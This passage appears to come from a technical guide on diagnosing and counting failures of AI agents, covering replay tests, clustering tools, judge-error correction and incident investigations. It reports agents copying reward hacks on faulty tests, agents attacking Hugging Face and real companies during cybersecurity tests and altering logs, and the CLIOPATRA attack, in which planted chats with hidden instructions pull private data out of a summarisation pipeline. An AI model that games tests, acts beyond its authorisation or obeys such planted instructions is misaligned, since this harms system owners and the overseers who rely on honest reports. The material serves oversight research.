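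Searching roughly doubled the cost on TRAIL, from $1.59 to $3.43 per trace with Opus. A majority vote among four independent Opus answers cost $6.52 and did worse than a single answer. When both searched, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 scored about the same as Claude Fable 5, so a more capable judge was not clearly better. All these models now have successors, which may do better.

### Following dependencies backwards

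*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) reports much higher accuracy with a method that doesn't use a language model for diagnosis. The method turns the log into a graph in which arrows connect each action to those it may have influenced. An arrow runs from an action to the same agent's next one, from a sent message to the agent that receives it, and from the action that produces a piece of data to the action that uses it. The software starts at the step where the error appears, follows the arrows backwards for up to ten stages, and collects everything it reaches.

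In the refund example, step 6 uses the account from step 3, which came from the lookup in step 2. But each action also has an arrow to the same agent's next action, so the software collects all six steps when it traces backwards. With a single agent, tracing backwards therefore hardly narrows the search, and the result depends on how the software ranks the candidates. It scores each step by its position (70%), its connections in the graph (20%), and its wording, changes of agent and stated confidence (10% combined).

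AgentTrace ranked the right step first in 94.9% of 550 cases and took 0.12 seconds per trace. A language model given the same traces scored 68.5%. These figures look far better than those of Raj and colleagues, but most of the difference probably comes from the test cases.

Wang generated all 550 cases from templates. Each began as a correct trace of 8 to 15 actions, into which a program inserted one bug and its consequences. The program placed 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3. Ranking steps by position alone found the bug in 87.3% of cases. AgentTrace also found 92.7% of the bugs at step 7 or later, so early placement can't be the whole explanation. The templates may put the bug at a regular distance from the visible error, which could help a ranking by position. Wang chose the weights using 50 further cases rather than real failures.

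Wang argues that position is informative in real systems too, since early plans shape everything that follows, but other data suggest that this varies. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), people labelled 486 failed runs from customer-service and coding benchmarks, which averaged 29.3 and 119.7 steps respectively. The critical errors often occurred midway through the run or late in it.

The comparison model, `gpt-4-0613`, is also old, dating from June 2023, so the 68.5% is weak evidence about current judges. In 82 of its 173 mistakes, the model chose the step where the error appeared.

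The tasks differ as well. AgentTrace is given the place where the error appeared and looks for one cause among about ten steps, while the judges on MegaRCA-Mix had to classify the cause from records thousands of times larger than a short message log. Version B's wrong payments would give AgentTrace no visible error to start from. The most frequent reason it failed on its own test cases was that a trace had several plausible causes, which is common in real runs. It may still be useful as a fast filter for failures that produce a visible error in systems with many agents, but nobody has shown that it is as accurate on deployed systems.

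One advantage of inserting errors is that the step that caused the failure is known. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the start of a successful run exactly, then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps a case only if the run then fails, so the labelled step did change the outcome. It has 12,326 such runs, but they average only 7.5 steps. *LongRCA Bench* instead contains 1,140 failures that arose in long tasks without inserted errors. These are more realistic, but their labels depend on someone's judgement.

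### Replaying the run with one step changed

Given how the decisive error is defined, operators can test for it directly by replaying the run from a chosen step with a different action and seeing whether the agent now succeeds. They also use replay to compare model versions, but in this test the model stays the same.

One successful rerun proves little, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore compare the changed action a′ with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action aₜ and then continues. They run k = 5 continuations of each and subtract the success rates:

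repair(t, a′) = (successes after a′)/k − (successes after aₜ)/k

If saving account 7735 at step 3 leads to five successes out of five, and repeating the original choice leads to one out of five, the repair score is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, or 80 percentage points.

The test environment is a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle recalls and record damaged stock. The study used 62 failures that agents tended to repeat, from runs averaging 66 steps. Thirteen models each read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The software removed free-text explanations from these actions because a model could otherwise have used them to give the agent a complete plan.

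Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. There were five failures that no model repaired, perhaps because some of them needed more than one correction. When the researchers forced a strong model to change only the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points. A high score means the model found an effective place to intervene, which may come after the decisive error.

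Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, use replay without proposing a correction. They restart the agent from many points in a failed run and estimate V(hₜ), its probability of success after the first t steps. The loss at step t, and that step's share of the total, are:

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)  and  ρₜ = Δₜ / V(h₀)

In a failed run, the shares add up to 1, so responsibility can be divided between steps. In the refund example, the model saved the wrong account at step 3 and skipped the confirmation at step 4. Suppose the run's chance of success is 0.8 at the start, 0.5 after step 3 (because the model often does confirm the account) and 0 after step 4. Step 3 then has 37.5% of the responsibility and step 4 has 62.5%. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest loss decisive, so they would choose step 4, but the decisive step is step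 3 under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

They applied this method to 47 failed runs of a coding agent based on an open Qwen model and compared the results with the answers of four OpenAI models acting as judges. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. At 64 of the 95 judge-labelled steps they tested, the chance of success did not fall. A human annotator did little better, as the chance did not fall at five of the ten steps tested. The newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

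The judges may still have been right about the mistakes, because the researchers had asked them for the first mistake, whereas V measures each step against the agent's usual behaviour. If the refund agent always saves the first account on the list, its chance of success for this customer is close to zero from the start. Step 3 then doesn't lower that chance any further, even though correcting it would rescue the run. Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the tasks that the agent sometimes completed, which were 21 of their 150. Their method suits failures that happen on only some runs, and Canale and Soulis's suits failures that keep recurring.

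Replay takes a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations per failed run. They could reproduce only 70 of 94 recorded runs exactly, even though the runs took place in isolated software containers without network access. The other 24 printed values that changed each time. Huo and colleagues note that current testing tools offer little support for controlling or recording such randomness.

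The shop also can't send real money again for each attempt. It needs a test copy of its payment system, the customer record as it stood during the original run, and the same model version. An LLM judge could then suggest three likely steps, and the shop could test only those. Five continuations and five placebos for each step would take 30 partial runs. Five attempts measure a success rate only in increments of 20 percentage points, so the shop could confirm a large effect but would need more attempts to detect a small one.

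## Estimating how common each kind of failure is

Replay can confirm that one refund failed because the agent saved the wrong account. The shop also needs to know how many other runs failed the same way, since a fault in one run out of 50 is more urgent than the same fault in one out of 5,000. Staff can't read every trace, so they have to estimate the number using software, a sample or both.

### Grouping summaries of runs

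One method is to have a language model summarise every run, group similar summaries and let people inspect the groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system of this kind that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. It has four stages:

1. A model answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as "What task did the user ask for?"
2. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into clusters. It assigns each list to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
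3. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. Software arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad topics to narrow ones.

For refund runs, the question could be "What went wrong, if anything?" The answers "paid the older account" and "used outdated account number" would probably end up in the same cluster, even if nobody had defined that failure mode in advance.

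Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics. It recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The 94% applies to topics, which are easier to identify than failures. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) points out that the original tests did not cover questions about a model's behaviour. If Claude is asked what went wrong and isn't given "nothing" as an option, it will name a problem, however minor, in every conversation.

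The size of a cluster is also a poor estimate of a failure rate. Two analyses of the same data produce different clusters, and one kind of failure may be split across several. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters for finding out what each category contains.

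In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The shop can read its own traces, so it can check a few dozen from each cluster for these errors.

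### Tools for agent traces

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool from the research organisation Transluce for analysing agents. It reports that Docent revealed that the test environment for the InterCode benchmark lacked software packages the agent tried to use, and that adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, Docent now searches for a behaviour by having a model examine each transcript separately, for example to see whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A second step groups the results by cause. Transluce treats counting how often a behaviour occurs as a separate job, for which users turn a vague description of the behaviour into detailed instructions for an LLM judge.

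*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Scale AI that also separates finding a pattern from counting it. Some agents read a small sample of traces and propose hypotheses. Other agents test each hypothesis on every trace and report how often it holds. In one example, an agent answered exam questions with the help of Python code. In 94 of 112 wrong answers, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model.

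Manglik and colleagues mainly tested whether the reports were useful. Six engineers used one report to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets, and its average success rate rose from 27.0% to 57.4%. Six others used a report from a simpler system and reached 43.2%. On a harder benchmark, the difference was only two percentage points and not statistically significant. Every engineer in a group worked from the same report, so the study is stronger evidence about the two reports than about the systems that produced them. The failure frequencies also still depend on how a language model interprets each trace. An analysis cost $44 on average.

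*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) avoids most of that cost by clustering the embeddings of individual steps and using a language model only to name the clusters, from a small sample of each. The software can then assign millions of steps cheaply, but wrong payments might be hard to find this way. Payments to the accounts ending 2210 and 7735 look almost the same, so both would probably fall into a cluster called "refund paid". Taxi also lets engineers search the full text and data, and a query that compares the account numbers would separate the two payments. Dar warns that old clusters can become misleading as an agent's behaviour changes.

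Some tools deliberately choose an unrepresentative set of traces. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) picks varied failures so that an optimiser gets examples of every major kind without hundreds of near-duplicates. This is a good way to discover failure modes, but the share of each mode in such a set can't be used to estimate how common it is.

### Privacy of the summaries

Clio protects privacy in four steps. The model leaves private details out of its summaries, the software drops clusters with too few users or conversations, the model leaves private details out of the cluster descriptions, and a final check removes any description that still contains them. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no clusters with private data.

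An attacker may be able to defeat these protections. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, ran a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats mixed with real ones. They added chats designed to join the target's cluster, with hidden instructions meant to make the model reveal the target's illness. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases.

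Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on its live system, because the attacker would not know which period a study covers and the planted chats would have to be picked in random sampling. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not cover attackers who plant conversations. They favour formal privacy guarantees, which a system called Urania provides.

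The minimum cluster size also removes rare failures, which is a drawback for failure analysis. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum size and the final check, and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. The shop could do the same when it investigates wrong payments.

### What flagged runs leave out

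The CNCF practitioners have hundreds of runs a day, so they use software to flag runs with loops, high costs or tool errors, and people review only those. This is a reasonable way to find urgent problems, but the flagged runs are not representative of how the agent fails.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds in a month and the software flags 500. Staff review all 500 and find 200 failures. They also review a random 2% of the other 9,500 runs, which is 190 runs, and find four failures. Each of those 190 runs represents 50, so the four failures represent 200. The estimated total is 400 failures, half of them in runs the software didn't flag.

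The mix of failures can be even further off than the total:

| | Runs | Reviewed | Timeouts found | Wrong payments found | Estimated timeouts | Estimated wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 180 | 20 | 180 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 190 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 690 | 180 | 24 | 180 | 220 |

Staff who read only the flagged runs would conclude that 90% of failures are timeouts. In the full estimate, 55% are wrong payments.

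The estimate is based on only four cases, so the 95% confidence interval for failures among the unflagged runs is wide, from about 80 to 500. The total could therefore be anywhere between 280 and 700. The sample still shows that the shop has failures that its flags miss, and reviewing more unflagged runs would narrow the range.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found a more extreme case in a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of the 100 test conversations they generated, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. The gate flagged a conversation only if the agent stopped answering or broke a fixed rule, so an order with an invented item in the basket could pass. The test conversations included many of the situations the gate handled worst, so ordinary customers would probably have run into fewer of these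 defects.

### Rare failures

Random samples are a poor way to find rare failures. If a failure occurs in one run out of 2,000, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one case is:

1 − (1,999/2,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

The shop would need to read about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong payment. If it reads 300 and finds none, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 wrong payments in 10,000 runs. This estimate uses a rule of thumb that puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the sample size.

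Sampling more heavily where the failure is likely helps. Suppose this failure affects only customers with two accounts, who make up 14% of requests. If it occurs in one in 280 of their runs, a sample of 300 of those runs has a 66% chance of including a case. To estimate the rate for all refunds, the shop multiplies the group's failure rate by 0.14. This method requires knowing which group is likely to be affected, and a failure that affects some other group would go unnoticed.

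A final-state check would work even better for wrong payments, because it covers all 10,000 runs. Sampling is most useful for failures that nobody has written a check for yet.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

An LLM judge can also cover every run, but it makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of failed runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of successful runs that it leaves unflagged. If θ is the true failure rate, the share of runs it flags is:

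flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the failures it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 10% of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected failure rate is 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. In 10,000 runs, that means 667 failures, of which the judge catches 533. It also flags 467 of the 9,333 successful runs, so nearly half of its 1,000 flags are false alarms.

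When failures are rare, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. With the same flags, the estimate would be 4.1% if the true specificity were 0.93 and 9.1% if it were 0.97. Staff would have to label about 460 successful runs to measure a specificity near 0.95 to within two percentage points. The confidence interval should therefore include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the flagged share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides such an interval and a way to allocate the labelling work to make it narrower.

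If a judge flags nothing, the correction can't recover the true rate, because the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever that rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei make this point about their ordering agent, where only human review revealed any defects.

### Measuring the errors for each failure mode

A judge may be good at detecting one failure mode and poor at another. To measure this, a team can have people label a random set of runs without seeing the judge's answers, recording whether each failure mode occurred. The judge answers the same yes-or-no questions about the same runs. For each mode, the team then calculates the judge's sensitivity from the runs that people labelled as having that failure, and its specificity from the rest.

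A random set will contain few examples of a rare kind of failure, so the shop has to add cases from complaints or payment checks. If it added only cases that the judge had flagged, the measured sensitivity would be 100%, no matter how many failures the judge had missed.

Suppose people have confirmed 40 cases of each of two failure modes:

| Failure mode | Confirmed cases | Flagged by the judge | Sensitivity |
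|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 40 | 38 | 0.95 |
| Wrong account | 40 | 12 | 0.30 |
| Both | 80 | 50 | 0.625 |

In a new month, the judge flags 95 timeouts and 30 wrong payments, with no false alarms. Dividing each count by the judge's sensitivity to that kind of failure gives an estimate of 100 of each. Dividing both counts by the combined sensitivity of 0.625 would give 152 timeouts and 48 wrong payments, and the shop would probably work on the timeouts first.

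Zhang, Wang and Lei found large differences of this kind. The ordering agent's judge sometimes caught replies in the wrong language, but almost never caught cases where the agent had lost track of an earlier proposal. This was partly because the scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge's free-text notes described 114 problems with order confirmation or basket contents, and the judge scored 113 of them under brand voice. Since a judge may describe a problem correctly and still put it in the wrong category, the shop should measure the judge's errors in whichever output it counts, the scores or the notes.

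Human labels contain errors too. When two people independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found 15 defects and the other found nine, with eight in common. Most of their disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. The judge's sensitivity may therefore be too high when measured against one person's labels, because it leaves out failures that both the judge and that person missed.

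### Measuring again after the agent changes

A judge's error rates also depend on the agent whose work it assesses. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B grade two other models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator in the correction. It was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. In mathematics the two values were much closer, at 0.64 and 0.67. The judge and the questions were the same for both models, so the difference came from the answers, although these were exam answers and not agent traces.

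This can make an agent seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose the shop updates its agent, and the new version writes more confident closing messages that cause the judge to miss more failures. The true failure rate is still 6.7%, but the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The flagged share drops from 10% to 8%, and the formula, using the old error rates, gives a failure rate of 4%. The shop would think it had cut failures by 40%. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the worse one look better, with apparently high confidence.

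Fiedler found that another estimator, PPI++, was more stable when the judge was poor. It starts from human labels on a random sample of the current agent's runs and uses the judge only to adjust them. In its simplest form:

estimate = failure rate found by people + (share flagged in all runs − share flagged in the labelled runs)

Suppose people find failures in 7% of the labelled runs, and the judge flags 11% of those runs but 10% of all runs. The estimate is then 7% + (10% − 11%) = 6%. The full version of the method multiplies the difference in parentheses by a factor chosen to reduce the estimate's uncertainty. With this method, the shop has to label a new set of runs for each version of the agent.

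### When runs influence each other

The calculations so far assume that runs fail independently. In practice, a ten-minute outage of the lookup tool can cause 40 timeouts, and agents that share files or memory can copy each other's mistakes.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the second problem in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automatic check. Each agent received a programming task in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code specially to pass that test and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

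Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

Neighbours may resemble each other for other reasons, so the experiments that changed only what an agent saw are stronger evidence of copying. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% cheated when the record of teammates' work contained no accepted cheats, and 96% cheated when it contained one. Rejecting cheats only partly helped. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated.

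The effect varied widely in strength. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. The results don't show how often this happens in deployed systems, because all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case without a planted cheat, in which one agent found a way to make unproven mathematical statements trivially true and others discovered its false proofs in a shared library.

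Dependence doesn't necessarily bias an estimated failure rate, but it makes the estimate less certain. The usual measure is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs in each group, and ρ measures how much more alike runs in the same group are than runs from different groups. It is 0 if they are no more alike, and 1 if all runs in a group have the same outcome. With groups of 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The shop's 1,000 runs then carry as much information as 1,000 / 3.7, or about 270, independent ones. If 8% of the 1,000 runs failed, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.8% to 11.2%, compared with 6.3% to 9.7% if the runs were independent.

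The shop can estimate ρ from labelled runs. If 8% of runs fail, two independent runs both fail 0.64% of the time. If two runs from the same group both fail 2.85% of the time, then:

ρ = (0.0285 − 0.0064) / (0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 0.30

Each group should contain runs that share something, such as a conversation, a customer, a memory or an hour of the day. In Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, agents that stayed in the same conversation cheated again on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Runs within one conversation would therefore be more alike than runs connected only by notes.

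Reviewing one run from each of 270 groups gives about as much information as reviewing ten runs from each of 100 groups, for roughly a quarter of the work. If the shop has already labelled every run in each group, it can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for 65,704 pairs of comments on 82 scientific papers, after a model had judged whether the comments in each pair were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and kept each paper's comments together. They also redrew the judge's sensitivity (measured as 61 out of 70) and specificity (91 out of 94), then reapplied the correction. The spread of the results reflects both uncertainty about the judge's error rates and the similarity of comments on the same paper.

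## Reconstructing a serious incident from the records

A failure rate helps the shop decide what to repair first, but some failures are serious enough to investigate individually. Suppose the refund agent sends 60 payments to the wrong accounts in one weekend. An investigation has five steps:

1. Fix the scope, meaning the dates, systems and questions to cover. The shop might take every refund from Friday to Monday and ask whether the agent or the payment service chose the accounts.
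2. Preserve the records before anyone repairs the system or a retention period runs out.
3. Build a timeline of the payments, the complaints and every change to the model, prompt, tools and harness.
4. Test rival explanations. If outdated customer records are to blame, the wrong payments should involve only customers who have changed banks. If a software update is to blame, they should start after the update.
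5. State what cannot be known, for example because a log is missing.

Investigators often have to return to an earlier step, because a gap in the timeline may show that the scope was too narrow.

### Three bugs in Claude

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models:

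| Bug | Start | What users could notice | Models | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | Worse answers, for some users only | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| A faulty server setting | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler fault that sometimes dropped the most probable next token | 26 August | Inconsistent answers to the same prompt | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

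The first bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers caused it to affect many more, reaching 16% in the worst hour two days later. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the traffic change. A timeline showing complaints alongside changes would have made the connection easier to see.

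Users' reports also contradicted each other. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's next messages usually went there too, so some people had a bad experience while others noticed nothing. The effects also varied by platform. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service, and the other two bugs did not affect outside platforms. To separate the causes, investigators needed the model, platform, date and specific symptom for each complaint.

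Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The compiler fault was also hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a bug. Detailed reports from users helped make up for this. The refund shop could reduce this problem by asking customers, when they complain, for permission to open their traces.

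Some uncertainty remained at the end. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September, ten minutes before announcing that it had identified the root causes.

### Claude Code in 2026

A similar problem affected the coding agent Claude Code the following spring. Users complained that it seemed less intelligent, forgetful and repetitive, and that they were reaching their usage limits too soon. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

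- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion continued at every later turn, and the agent lost track of why it had taken earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
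- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's text. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms depended on when people used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic quickly ruled out the service that runs the models, which left the product software. It also believes the deletion bug explains the complaints about usage limits. The changed history prevented the system from reusing stored work, so each request used up more of the limit.

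The deletion bug had passed code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One ran only inside the company, and the other suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. An operator who wants to reproduce a failure should therefore record the software version and active experiments for each run.

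Several weeks of internal tests had also shown no harm from the new prompt instruction. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. A drop in one test is more likely to be chance when more tests are run, but this one appeared in both models that Anthropic reports on.

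Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs possible. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that those users needed information during the incident, not several weeks later. A company can publish a dated list of known symptoms and recent changes before it knows the cause, and doing so may also improve the reports it receives.

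### The METR and Redwood investigation

Anthropic investigated its own products in both cases. Outsiders examined the records of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. The incident happened in test runs, not a deployed service, but the method of investigation is unusually well documented.

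*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI, spread over three visits. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did and why, whether the agents worked together and whether they hid their actions. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate.

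OpenAI chose the dates to cover and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free API credits for the analysis. They say they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

Some measures OpenAI took to contain the problem made the investigation harder. On 6 July it replaced the system that held an earlier message board, which erased the messages. After the incident it deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so the investigators could not query it or rerun its decisions. Agents had also altered parts of some records, so an operator needs a copy of the log that agents cannot write to.

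### Checking whether the records are complete

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agent behind only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

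For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, alongside over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators sampled another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and believed they had found the agent behind six more. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

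With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for 93% is about 86% to 97%. The check also started from messages on the main board, so it could not measure activity that left no message there.

The refund shop could similarly draw 100 refunds at random from the payment service's list and look for the trace of each. If seven had no trace, the shop would know its logs were incomplete before it drew conclusions from them.

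The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a date command, and assumed the actions between those moments were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 12:00 and then 12:10 twenty messages later, the fifth message after 12:00 would get the time 12:02:30.

They tested this by hiding known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But most of the tests came from stretches with many known times. Elsewhere the estimates could be off by hours, which is too inaccurate to show which of two agents acted first.

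### Errors by the AI analysts

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. Wijk and colleagues therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many messages and selected parts of transcripts themselves but had to rely heavily on the agents' conclusions.

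LLM judges make many mistakes on long traces in benchmarks, and they made many in this investigation too. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early scan for deception missed a kind of misconduct that a later, more specific scan found in many transcripts.

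The analysts also tended to be too charitable because they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make the deception clear, and a second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

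These errors affect how far to trust the findings about motive. The agents may have attacked to get the answers to their tasks, or to learn how the test would score them. An analyst examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and judged that the main motive was scoring for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues favour the scoring explanation, but they had no time to check these labels carefully. They also could not explain why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

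### How Anthropic inferred recklessness

Anthropic had access to the models involved in its own incidents and could run experiments on them. Its September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

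Anthropic published a first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth incident in transcripts that the scan had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements.

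To test those beliefs, researchers replayed parts of the transcripts with the evidence changed. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name closely resembled that of its fictional target. These are the shares of reruns in which it took any action on the company's site, including just reading pages:

| Change to the transcript | Reruns with action on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
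| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that the attack was unauthorised did. Anthropic calls the original behaviour reckless because the model attacked a system it believed was real without checking whether it had permission.

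At one decision point, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of reruns. Stronger evidence of a real system raised that share to 88%, but the model continued in about 45% of reruns either way. It did drop its original plan when told directly that the host was on the public internet. Fresh copies of the model judged 79% of the tool results from the incident to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly made that judgement in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

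Reruns can also show that a model's apparent caution was unusual. An internal research model stopped its attack after it recognised a real company's name, but when researchers restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Some of the misbehaviour in reruns may just continue harmful behaviour from earlier in the transcript. Language models graded the results, so Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in the exact percentages.

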